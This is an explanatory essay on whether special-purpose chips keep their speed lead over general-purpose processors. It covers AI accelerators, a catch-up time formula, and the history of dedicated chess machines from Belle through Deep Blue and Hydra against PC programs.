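# Special-purpose versus general-purpose hardware for AI: do custom chips keep pace with mainstream processors?

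## What counts as special-purpose hardware, and what "keeping pace" means

A special-purpose chip, which engineers also call a dedicated or custom chip, has circuits suited to one task or a narrow family of tasks. A general-purpose processor can run any program by fetching instructions from memory and executing them. The usual example is the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer. A special-purpose chip is normally much faster at its task than a CPU from the same year, and it uses less energy.

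Most people accept that advantage but disagree about how long it lasts. CPU makers keep releasing better models that run old programs faster without any work by the programmer, while a custom chip doesn't improve after it is made. The argument goes back at least to the chess machines of the 1980s and 1990s, such as IBM's Deep Blue, and now concerns the chips that train and run AI systems.

McKenney (2017), in *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, explains the advantage of special-purpose hardware with a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. A CPU works through the lists in a loop. For each pair, it decodes instructions, adds one to a counter, tests whether the counter has reached the end, and jumps back to the top. Only multiplying the pairs and adding up the products contribute to the result. The rest is overhead that a circuit built only for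 dot products can leave out.

A modern CPU also wastes work by guessing which way a program will branch and starting on the instructions that would follow. If the guess is wrong, it throws the results away. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) reports that an Intel Core i7 wasted 19% of its instructions this way, on average, over a set of test programs. It also reports that reading a block from even a small cache (a store of recent data close to the processor) takes about 200 times the energy of adding two integers, so designers who know in advance what data a task needs, and when, can save a lot of energy. They can often use less precise numbers too. Neural networks regularly run on 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number, while a CPU's circuits usually handle 32 or 64.

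Some tasks gain very little from custom hardware. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) list what a calculation needs to benefit much: many steps that can run in parallel, a stable and regular pattern, few trips to memory for each step, and tolerance for low precision. Databases don't meet these conditions; one expert told them that a database chip would be very useful, but that the calculations don't suit one.

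### From flexible to fixed

Chips range from flexible to fixed, with the CPU at the flexible end. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip that performs many simple calculations at once, is next. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison, a typical GPU runs at about a third of the CPU's clock frequency but does about 100 times as many calculations per cycle. This makes it about 30 times faster on work that splits into enough parallel pieces, but slower than the CPU on work that doesn't split.

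GPUs became more general-purpose, then more specialized. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia, the leading maker, replaced separate circuits for different graphics jobs in 2006 with a uniform set of cores that could do a broader range of work. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which only multiply and add matrices (grids of numbers), because these operations make up most of the computation in neural networks. A first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps.

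A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can rewire its internal connections after manufacture. ASU Engineering's *The hardware revolution behind AI* describes how the owner can load a new configuration to get a circuit for a different job. The FPGA is hard to place on the scale from special-purpose to general-purpose hardware because it can become many different circuits over its life but is only one at any moment.

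The wiring of an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is fixed at the factory for one application and can't be changed afterwards, but an ASIC often outperforms both general-purpose processors and other AI chips, according to Built In's *AI Chips*. The article counts Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a family of chips for neural networks, as an ASIC. Hennessy and Patterson reserve the term for chips with a single function whose code rarely changes. They class the TPU with the GPU as an accelerator, a chip that takes over one kind of work from a CPU. Both descriptions are fair, because nobody can alter a TPU's circuits, but users can run many different neural networks on them.

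The most specialized kind of chip runs a single trained model. The HC1, from the Canadian start-up Taalas, runs only the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are part of the silicon, so running a different model requires a different chip. Taalas claims a speed of over 17,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* puts that at almost ten times the speed of earlier systems. AMD (2026), which makes both CPUs and GPUs, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas.

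People classify the GPU differently depending on what they compare it with. Thompson and Spanuth compare it with the CPU and call it the most common specialised processor, while Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* compares it with the Taalas chip and calls it general-purpose. A claim that general-purpose hardware is winning or losing therefore means little unless its author names the two chips being compared.

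### Nodes, foundries and design costs

Two chips can also differ in speed because they were made with different manufacturing technology. Each generation of that technology is called a process node and is named by a length, such as 0.6 micron in the 1990s or 3 nanometres for recent chips. Each new node has smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip, so more of them fit and they switch faster on less power. Comparing chips from different nodes mixes the effect of specialisation with the effect of manufacturing. The specialisation gain is therefore the factor by which a dedicated chip outperforms a general-purpose chip from the same node.

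Moore's law is a forecast about transistor density. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that density would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Hennessy and Patterson date the start of a slowdown to about 2000 and find that by 2018 density was roughly 15 times lower than he had forecast. Hennessy (2026) says in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between manufacturing nodes is increasing.

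Robert Dennard's companion forecast, Dennard scaling, was that transistors would draw less power as they shrank, so a square millimetre of silicon would use about the same power however many transistors it held. While this held, each new generation of chips could run faster without overheating. Thompson and Spanuth say it ended in 2004 or 2005; Hennessy and Patterson say it slowed sharply in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. Chip makers responded by putting several processor cores on one chip, which speeds up only programs that can be split into parallel parts, and CPU speed has grown more slowly since.

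Most designers of AI chips have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the world's AI chips. So a newcomer with a custom design can in principle use the same node as the largest CPU maker.

The obstacle to making a specialised chip is the one-off design cost, which a company must pay before the first working chip exists, however many it then makes. Thompson and Spanuth put this cost at about $80 million for a specialised chip on leading-edge technology in 2018, and about $30 million on an older generation. The $80 million adds $8,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 10,000, but $80 if it makes a million. CPU makers sell enough chips to keep the added cost per chip low, while the maker of a chip for one narrow task often cannot.

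### Four meanings of "keeping pace"

People who ask whether custom chips keep pace may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

The simplest measure of keeping pace is which chip is faster today. According to Hennessy and Patterson, Google's first TPU, in service since 2015, ran six common neural-network workloads 29 times as fast as a CPU on a weighted average and used less than half the power. A comparison at one date doesn't show whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

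A single chip does not get faster, so growth here means the improvement across a line of chips, which continues as long as the maker keeps designing new ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs doubled every 1.67 years for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers and every 1.43 years on 16-bit numbers, in data from the mid-2000s to 2025. Such rates depend heavily on what one counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about GPU progress, for comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits, which gives nearly double the progress they find.

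A buyer may care more about speed per dollar, or price-performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the price of a top Nvidia GPU of 2025 at almost five times that of top server CPUs from Intel and AMD, so a GPU that was only four times as fast on a task would deliver less speed per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the speed of a leading AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling roughly every year and a half, while performance per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years. Prices rose in the meantime. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022.

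Finally, owners keep hardware for years, so one can ask which chip is ahead on average over its working life. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. Thompson and Spanuth compare how much a buyer would get over the whole period from a dedicated chip of constant speed and from a series of improving CPUs with the same total cost. The dedicated chip can win that comparison even if newer CPUs overtake it before the end.

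### The catch-up time

How long a lead lasts follows from two numbers. Suppose that a dedicated chip, on the day of its release, is A times as fast as the best ordinary processor, and that ordinary processors double in speed every T years. After t years the newest ordinary processor is 2^(t/T) times as fast as the one on sale at the start. The dedicated chip has not changed. The two are level when

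2^(t/T) = A

and taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

t = T × log2(A).

This is the catch-up time. The term log2(A) is simply the number of doublings that lead from 1 to A.

A common choice for T is 1.5 years, the doubling time that Hennessy and Patterson give for CPUs from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. A tenfold lead takes about 3.3 doublings to close, so it lasts 5 years. A thousandfold lead is a hundred times larger but lasts only three times as long, because it takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, to close.

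The result is sensitive to T. *AI Chips*, published in 2020 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, equated a thousandfold advantage in efficiency with 26 years of Moore's-law improvement in CPUs, which is the same calculation with a T of about 2.6 years.

| Lead at release (A) | Catch-up time, T = 1.5 years | Catch-up time, T = 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
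| 10 | 5 years | 8.6 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 26 years |

The same model gives the average speed over a chip's working life. With a tenfold lead for the dedicated chip, T = 1.5, and a life of 3.9 years, a rival who always owns the newest CPU ends with one about 6 times as fast as the first and averages 2.8 times the starting speed. At that point the dedicated chip is still about 1.65 times as fast as the newest CPU and has done about 3.6 times as much work as the rival. If its owner kept it running, newer CPUs would pass it in speed after 5 years, but the rival's total output would not match the chip's until nearly 8.

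All of this assumes that nobody redesigns the dedicated chip. If its maker moves the design to a new node, and the design gains as much from the move as CPUs have gained in the meantime, the lead returns to A. With a tenfold lead, T = 1.5 and a redesign every three years, the lead would shrink to 2.5 before each redesign restored it, and CPUs would never catch up. The catch-up time is then the deadline for the next design, and the dedicated chip stays ahead only if someone pays the one-off cost again by then.

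The formula also assumes that the task and the algorithm (the method of calculation) stay the same. A CPU can switch to a better algorithm with a change of software, but a fixed chip may not be able to switch at all. If a better language model appears, an HC1 can lose its value at once, even if it still runs the old model fast. Taalas says it can fit a new model by changing only two metal layers of the design, but Network World points out that this doesn't update chips customers already own. Manoj Chandra Jha, an analyst quoted by Network World, advises buyers to treat the chip and model as one asset with a short life.

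T is not constant in practice either, because CPU growth has slowed. The main views on whether custom chips keep pace differ much more over these assumptions than over the arithmetic.

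## Chess machines against ordinary computers, 1980 to 2009

Chess is a good test of whether custom hardware keeps pace. Engineers built special chess machines from the late 1970s to the mid-2000s, ordinary computers ran chess programs throughout, and the rules stayed the same. Chess also has a rating scale, on which an average tournament player is rated about 1500 and a typical grandmaster (the highest title) 2500 or more. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated about 2815 in 1997. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points.

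A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists the legal moves in the current position, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. One move by one side is a ply. The program scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards from these scores, assuming that both sides play their best moves. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that a typical position has about 38 moves, so each extra ply would multiply the work by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as the program finds one reply that refutes it, reduces this factor to about six.

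In the 1970s programmers noticed that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. A machine six times as fast could search one ply deeper, so it should gain about 200 points without any new ideas about chess. This made special hardware attractive.

### From Belle to Deep Thought

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories started work on their chess machine, Belle, in the 1970s. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, an online encyclopedia of computer chess, the original software version searched 200 positions per second and the finished machine about 160,000, an 800-fold gain. Thompson and Condon used standard logic parts rather than custom chips, wiring them into circuits to generate moves, score positions and store positions already searched. The machine cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

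Belle's speed helped it less than one might expect. At the 1980 World Computer Chess Championship, it searched about 1,000 times as many positions per second as CHAOS, a program that examined only the more promising moves. The two still finished level after four rounds, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1980*, and Belle won the title in a play-off game.

Thompson also had Belle play against itself at different search depths, and found that the gain per ply shrank beyond about eight plies. But Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) report in *Deep Blue System Overview* that the faster machines of the 1980s played well above what Belle's results predicted for their speed. They were unsure why, but suggested, among other things, that deep searches need different chess knowledge.

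Hitech, which Hans Berliner and others built at Carnegie Mellon University, used 64 chips to generate moves, one for each square of the board. In 1985 its creators told the Los Angeles Times that it was 50% faster than any other chess machine (*Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess*). Its main rival was Cray Blitz, Robert Hyatt's program for Cray supercomputers, which were general-purpose machines. Cray Blitz searched about 100,000 positions per second, nearly as many as Hitech, and beat it to the 1986 world title on a tie-break. General-purpose hardware could still match a dedicated machine at that point, but only if it was one of the most powerful computers in the world.

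Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, put a refined version of Belle's move generator on a single chip. The chip had 35,925 transistors, made with a coarse 3-micron process, and could process up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips together. But the first machine to use it examined only 50,000 positions per second, because an ordinary workstation did the rest of the work in software. When Hsu moved the control of the search into hardware as well, the speed rose to between 400,000 and 500,000 positions per second. This machine, ChipTest, had parts worth no more than $1,000. It won the 1987 North American championship and beat Cray Blitz on the way.

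Its successor, Deep Thought, had two chess processors on one circuit board and reached 750,000 positions per second. In November 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, the first grandmaster to lose a tournament game to a computer. But Kasparov won both games of an exhibition match in October 1989 against a six-processor version that searched more than two million positions per second. By then IBM had hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell to build a much faster machine. In 1991 they finished an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, which searched three to five million positions per second with 14 processors.

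### Inside the Deep Blue chip

IBM's final machine, Deep Blue, used a new chip that took more than three years to design. Unlike the chip in ChipTest, it could play chess by itself. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes how the chip worked.

The move generator is an 8 × 8 array of silicon cells, one for each square of the chessboard, wired together to match the ways pieces move. Each cell has a four-bit memory for the type and colour of the piece on its square.

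To generate a move, the chip first finds the most valuable piece that the side to move can capture. Every cell containing one of that side's pieces sends signals along the lines the piece attacks. Signals from bishops, rooks and queens pass through empty cells and stop at the first occupied one. If a signal reaches an enemy piece, the cell there raises a priority signal. The priority order, from highest to lowest, is queen, rook, bishop, knight, pawn. A circuit connected to all 64 cells picks the highest-priority signal. If the enemy king is under attack, the opponent's last move was illegal and the chip abandons the position.

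The chip then finds the least valuable piece that can make the capture. The victim's cell sends signals outwards along every line from which a piece could take it. Where a signal meets a piece that can move that way, that piece's cell raises a priority signal again, but in the reverse order, with pawns first. Suppose that a white pawn and a white rook both attack the black queen, and the rook also attacks a knight. The first step picks the queen and the second picks the pawn, so the chip tries the pawn's capture of the queen first.

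Move order determines how much work alpha-beta pruning saves. A program that tries good moves first finds refutations early and can search roughly twice as deep as it could without pruning, but pruning saves nothing if it tries the worst moves first.

The circuit works out all the possible moves at once and then outputs only one. Hsu remarks that this would be unacceptable in a program, but the cells work in parallel, so computing the unused moves takes no extra time. Belle stored a list of the moves it had already tried, while Hsu's chip recalculates that list each time from the last move searched. Recalculating is slower than a lookup in software, but in hardware it is about as fast and takes less space.

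Scoring positions was harder to fit on the chip. In a 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu explains that a circuit computing every term in parallel would have been too big for one chip, so he split the evaluation into two parts. The fast part takes one clock cycle and adds up the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its particular square. If that rough score is clearly good or clearly bad, the chip skips the slow part. Otherwise, the slow part takes 11 cycles to scan the board column by column for features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. It fills nearly half of the chip's core, though the chip runs it on only about 15% of positions in a search of realistic depth.

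The chip averaged about ten clock cycles per position, at 40 to 50 nanoseconds per cycle, or 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. It had 1.5 million transistors on a 0.6-micron process and used about one watt.

Hsu estimated in 1999 that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position, which made one chip equal to a computer running 100 billion instructions per second. Four years earlier, he and his colleagues had assumed only 2,000 to 3,000. The chip gained some features between the two estimates, but hardly enough to explain a more than tenfold difference. Both estimates are also for a CPU program that copies the chip's method, which a sensible programmer would not write.

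The chip's circuits were fixed, but software set the weight of each feature in the evaluation, and the team changed some weights between games in the 1997 match. Hsu also left a connection for an FPGA that could recognise new features of a position, though the team didn't use it in that match.

### The whole machine and its first tests

The 1997 Deep Blue had 30 IBM RS/6000 computers with 16 chess chips each, 480 chips in all. In a 12-ply search, one computer searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 computers then searched these for four more plies in software, which produced about a million. The chess chips searched the last four plies, along with any captures needed to reach a quiet position.

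General-purpose processors handled two-thirds of the search depth but less than 1% of the positions. The team could therefore keep the complicated, changeable part of the search in software, where it could follow forcing lines to about 40 plies without slowing the machine down.

Deep Blue's chips could each search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, for a combined peak of about one billion. The machine sustained about 200 million, a fifth of that. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made it two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge. An earlier version, half as fast, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, and Deep Blue beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

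Tests in early 1997 compared the chess chips with ordinary computers more directly. Hsu's team played a single chip against two of the top PC programs. A hardware bug and a reduced clock speed had slowed the chip to 7% to 14% of its normal rate, about the search speed of the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. The chip won all ten games. The team played 30 more games with either the single chip or Deep Blue Jr., a version with several chips in one workstation. Over the 40 games, the chess chips scored 95%, which corresponds to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points.

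The two sides searched at about the same speed in the first ten games, so the chip's advantage there must have come from something other than speed, most likely its much richer evaluation. Hsu warned against treating the rating gap as a measure of real playing strength, because the commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses that his chips repeatedly exploited. But earlier, at the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, a Deep Blue prototype drew with one PC program, WChess, and lost to another, Fritz, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*.

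### What people expected in 1990

Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, part of the chess chapter of the book *Parallel Computing Works!*, sets out a forecast from 1990 of what engineers could build within five years. It starts from Deep Thought at roughly 500,000 positions per second. Better design and fabrication, with speed doubling every year, would make each processor about 30 times as fast. A machine with about 1,000 such processors would gain another factor of 250, as parallel search wastes some of the work. The product is

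500,000 × 30 × 250 = 3.75 billion positions per second.

Five years later the best machine in Hsu's line was still searching a few million positions per second. Deep Blue in 1997, two years after the forecast's target date, sustained about a nineteenth of the forecast speed. The forecast implied the full work of 250 chips, each searching 15 million positions per second. Hsu's chip searched 2 to 2.5 million, and Deep Blue's 480 chips together did the work of 80 to 100 running at full speed.

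The chapter said only that such a machine was "not out of the question" and didn't predict that anyone would build it. Hsu's account suggests that money and priorities were as limiting as technology. He treated speed as secondary to chess knowledge and used a chip manufacturing process that was no longer state of the art. He also wrote that adding more computers and chips could have produced a machine more than a hundred times as fast as Deep Blue for a customer willing to pay.

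Deep Blue's builders were too optimistic as well. In October 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected a machine with 1,000 chips, searching a billion positions per second, to play its first game in 1992. They reached a fifth of that speed, five years late. Their estimate of the speed they needed was more accurate. In 1995 they estimated that Deep Thought trailed a well-prepared Kasparov by about 550 rating points, or three plies. Each ply takes six times the speed, so three plies take 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed. Multiplying Deep Thought's 700,000 positions per second by 216 gives about 150 million, and Deep Blue won with 200 million.

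The forecasts also differed over how much faster hardware would improve play. The 1990 article predicted that a thousandfold speed-up would add 800 rating points, or about 80 per doubling, while Robinson assumes 40 per doubling above a rating of 2500. Deep Blue was about eight doublings faster than Deep Thought, which played at about 2600, so its rating should have been near 3250 by the article's estimate and 2920 by Robinson's. Its performance against Kasparov was about 2875, which fits Robinson's assumption better, although Hsu himself pointed out that six games prove little.

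### PC programs catch up

IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue. Hsu planned a faster chip for home computers, but the 1997 design did not change while PCs improved. The catch-up formula describes this situation.

The tests with the slowed chip suggest that at full speed it was roughly 7 to 14 times as fast as a PC program, since it matched one at 7% to 14% of its normal speed. With CPU speed doubling every 1.5 years, PCs would close that gap in four to six years, between 2001 and 2003. In January 2003 the program Deep Junior, on a commercially available computer, searched about three million positions per second, slightly more than one Deep Blue chip.

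The complete machine had a much larger lead, at between 600 and 1,400 times the speed of the PC program. Under the formula, PCs would need about 14 to 16 years to close it, so they should have caught up between 2011 and 2013.

| Year | Dedicated machine | Process node | Positions per second | Program on an ordinary computer | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Belle, standard logic parts | – | 160,000 | CHAOS | about 160 |
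| 1985–86 | Hitech, 64 move-generator chips | not known | 120,000 to 175,000 | Cray Blitz, Cray supercomputer | 100,000 |
| 1987 | ChipTest, one move-generator chip | 3 micron | 400,000 to 500,000 | – | – |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, two processors | 3 micron | 750,000 | – | – |
| 1991 | Deep Thought 2, 14 processors | not known | 3 to 5 million | – | – |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, first version | 0.6 micron | 100 million | – | – |
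| 1997 | Deep Blue, 480 chips | 0.6 micron | 200 million | Commercial program, Pentium Pro PC | 140,000 to 350,000 (estimate from Hsu's tests) |
| 2003 | – | – | – | Deep Junior | 3 million |
| 2005–06 | Hydra, PC cluster with FPGAs | not known | 150 million | Deep Fritz, two dual-core Xeons | 8 million |
| 2009 | – | – | – | Pocket Fritz 4, mobile phone | under 20,000 |

The numbers in the table show how machines of the same family improved, but they are a poor guide for comparing different programs. Steffan, a contributor to the Computer Chess Club forum, points out that programs vary in how much they compute for each position and how well they do it. Adding chess knowledge to a program on a CPU requires more instructions, so the program examines fewer positions per second, whereas on a chip or an FPGA it requires more circuits, which may hardly affect the speed.

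Sources disagree on the speed of the chess machine Hitech. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Berliner's own figure of about 175,000 positions per second, while Hsu and his colleagues, who built its rival, gave 120,000.

PC programs reached world-championship strength well before 2011. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in early 2003 and 2–2 with another version of Fritz that November. In November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov, a former champion of the world chess federation, beat Fritz. His is the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

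In late 2006 Kramnik, still world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz. The program ran on an ordinary computer with two dual-core Intel Xeon processors and examined eight million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Kramnik had a copy of the program to practise against for more than a month, while IBM had refused to show Kasparov Deep Blue's recent games. But Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

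None of these programs ever played Deep Blue, so the comparison relies on their results against human opponents at different times. Still, it seems unlikely that Deep Blue would have been clearly better than the Deep Fritz of 2006. PCs matched Deep Blue's strength within nine years, while still examining far fewer positions per second.

In the Coding Horror post *Chess*, the programmer Jeff Atwood reports that his new home PC, with an Intel Core 2 Duo, could examine 4.45 million positions per second. By his timeline, Deep Blue's predecessor examined more than that in 1991. He also cites a January 2006 estimate that 24 computers, each with two dual-core processors, would match Deep Blue. By that estimate, each of the 96 cores would examine about two million positions per second, so one core had become about as fast as one of Hsu's chips.

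### Hydra, the last big chess machine

One team kept redesigning dedicated hardware. Chrilly Donninger and his colleagues built a machine called Brutus around an FPGA, and then, with money from the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, a larger successor called Hydra. They could change the chess circuits on an FPGA without waiting for a factory to make new chips.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Hydra* describes a machine that divided the work much as Deep Blue did. A cluster of ordinary PC servers searched the upper part of the tree, and FPGA cards searched the last three plies and evaluated the positions. Each card received about 100,000 of these jobs per second. The circuits took up about three-quarters of the FPGA's logic.

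Hydra examined about 150 million positions per second, slightly fewer than Deep Blue, but searched about 18 plies deep, compared with Deep Blue's typical 12. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, Deep Blue would have had to examine 47,000 times as many to search six plies deeper. Hydra reached this depth largely through better pruning, including a technique called the null move, in which the program lets one side pass and stops searching the line if that side is still doing well. The extra plies are worth less than plies searched in full, because pruning sometimes discards a good move.

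Brutus came third in the World Computer Chess Championship of 2002 and fourth in 2003, behind programs running on ordinary computers. Hydra then beat Shredder, one of the best PC programs, 5.5 to 2.5 in August 2004. In June 2005, using only half of its nodes, it beat Michael Adams, the seventh-ranked player in the world, 5.5 to 0.5. So in 2004 and 2005 a dedicated machine with up-to-date methods was still ahead, although unlike the PC programs it needed a whole cluster.

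Hydra did less well in "freestyle" tournaments, where people could use any computers and programs. Neither of its two entries reached the quarter-finals in June 2005. It won the April 2006 event with all 64 nodes running, but tied for fifth to sixteenth place that June, when it played its last games.

In June 2009, Christopher Lutz, the grandmaster who prepared Hydra's openings, announced that its sponsors had ended the project. The sponsors gave no technical reason, so we can't conclude that competition from PCs was the cause. By 2008, though, the Hydra team was already working on Cryptic, a new program for ordinary multiprocessor computers, and hoped to make it the best chess engine on a single machine.

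### How much of the catch-up was software?

PC programs benefited from faster processors and better methods at the same time. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment that separates the two effects by running a modern chess engine at the speed of old computers.

The engine was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest without a neural network. In about 10,000 simulated matches, it played against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines with known ratings. To imitate a slower computer, the experimenter limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in a game. The experimenter used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and to the year when such processors came out.

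At about 100,000 MIPS, a typical speed for a recent computer, Stockfish had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. The 100 MHz version of Intel's 486 chip, from 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. So an ordinary desktop computer running modern software could have played at world-champion level three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

By Hsu's higher estimate, Deep Blue did the equivalent of eight trillion general-purpose operations per second, more than 100,000 times as many as a 486. Assuming only 2,500 instructions per position, the ratio is still about 7,000. The article's own figure for the software gain is smaller because it compares Stockfish with the best PC engines of each period. It puts the gain at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

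In the same data, increasing processor speed from 68 to 100,000 MIPS, about ten and a half doublings, added 550 points, or about 50 per doubling. If the two counts of positions are taken at face value, Deep Fritz's 25-fold shortfall against Deep Blue in 2006 would have lowered its rating by around 230 points, and better software had to make up the difference.

The experiment has weak points. Nobody ran Stockfish on a real 486. The simulated computers had as much memory as modern ones, which may be unrealistic for very old machines, according to the article, and the conversion from processor speed to calendar year could be off by up to two years. The ratings come from games between engines, which can exaggerate a difference, as Hsu's 40 test games show. The speed estimates have an error of less than 50%, according to the article, which is too small to matter when the gain is a factor of 100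 or more.

Results on a real device support this. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a 528 MHz mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, so the rating isn't directly comparable with Deep Blue's, but the difference in speed is large enough to allow for that.

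Some software improvements don't carry over to old hardware. On computers from the era of the 386 processor, Stockfish's advantage over older engines shrank, because a very slow machine can't do much with any method. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on a simulated 1990s Pentium. It also lost more strength than Stockfish on slow CPUs, especially without a GPU, and some older computers couldn't have run its larger networks at all.

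## The view that dedicated hardware keeps its lead

Nobody redesigned Deep Blue after 1997, and PC programs caught up with it. Some engineers conclude that it lost its lead because IBM cancelled the project, and that this shows little about custom chips in general. On this view, a new chess machine built with up-to-date technology would have been as far ahead of new PCs as Deep Blue was of the PCs of its day.

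In *Re: But Not Yet As Good As Deep Blue '97*, a post on the Computer Chess Club forum, Hyatt (2000) responded to someone who had asked whether a PC running at one or two gigahertz could ever overtake Deep Blue. He wrote that whatever commodity microprocessors could do, Deep Blue or a successor could easily do 1,000 times faster. He expected the existing machine to stay out of reach for at least five more years, perhaps nearly ten, by which time Hsu could build another that would be "untouchable" for a further five to ten. Hyatt held this view even though he wrote chess programs for general-purpose computers himself, first Cray Blitz and then Crafty, which he was still developing.

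He also expected Deep Blue to keep its advantage in evaluating positions, since extra chess knowledge did not slow it down. Hsu gives an example in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). While Hsu was designing the 1997 chip, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin pointed out that it can help to line up pieces on a closed file (a column of the board) and wait for the best moment to open it. Hsu built a bonus for this into the hardware, and Deep Blue used the idea to restrict Kasparov in the second game.

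Hyatt's estimate of five to ten years from 2000 held up fairly well, since Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in late 2006. But Deep Fritz was far slower than Deep Blue and won thanks to better software. Hyatt had allowed for this. He thought the PCs of 2000 were fast enough in theory and lacked only the programming, and his claim of a permanent lead was about the hardware.

The figure of 1,000 falls within the range of 600 to 1,400 estimated from Hsu's tests, but it is for 480 chess chips against one PC. A single chip's lead was only about 7- to 14-fold, though it would have been larger on a current process node.

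In his 2005 interview, Hsu said that if Deep Blue's development had continued, the machine would by then have been pocket-sized and could probably still have beaten Kasparov. A rough calculation makes the size plausible. A 90-nanometre process, which small design teams were using by 2006 and 2007, fits about (600/90)² = 44 times as many circuits into the same area as Deep Blue's 0.6-micron process. To match the peak speed of 480 old chips, 44 copies of the circuit would have to run at 11 times the old clock frequency, or about 220 to 275 MHz. Other custom chips made with the 90-nanometre process ran at nearly 500 MHz. The machine would still have needed an ordinary processor for the upper part of the search.

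### The constant-ratio argument

Hyatt and Hsu both assume that the makers of dedicated chips benefit from manufacturing progress as much as CPU makers do. Suppose that each new process node makes a CPU f times as fast, and that moving a dedicated design to the new node makes it f times as fast too. If the dedicated chip is s times as fast to begin with, the ratio of the two speeds after n nodes is

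(s × fⁿ) / fⁿ = s.

Manufacturing progress cancels out, and the specialisation gain, s, remains.

The lead still shrinks between redesigns. If CPU speed doubles every 1.5 years, Hyatt's thousandfold lead would fall to about a hundredfold after five years and about tenfold after ten. Even one redesign per decade would keep the dedicated machine well ahead.

Design time also reduces the lead. If a project takes five years and stays with the process node it started on, CPUs become about ten times as fast before the new chip is ready. In *Current Status of GRAPE Project*, Makino (2008) draws on two decades of building special-purpose computers for astronomy. He argues that such a machine needs a short development time, because it has no value if general-purpose computers are just as fast when it is finished.

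The argument also depends on both kinds of chip turning extra transistors into speed equally well. The dedicated chip may do this better for tasks that split into many identical pieces, because its designer can fill the new space with more copies of the same circuit. CPU designers have used much of their extra space for caches and for circuits that predict which instructions come next, which add less speed. If so, the ratio of the dedicated chip's speed to the CPU's would grow over time for these tasks.

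### Where the gain comes from

A CPU uses very little of its energy on calculation. *[Read Paper] Domain-Specific Hardware*, a set of notes on a 2020 paper by Dally and colleagues, gives figures for 28-nanometre chips. Adding two 32-bit integers takes 63 femtojoules, while executing an add instruction on an ARM A-15 takes over 250,000, about 4,000 times as much. The extra energy goes to fetching and decoding the instruction, supplying the data, and scheduling the instruction among others. Even in a simple processor that executes instructions in order, these overheads take more than 90% of the energy.

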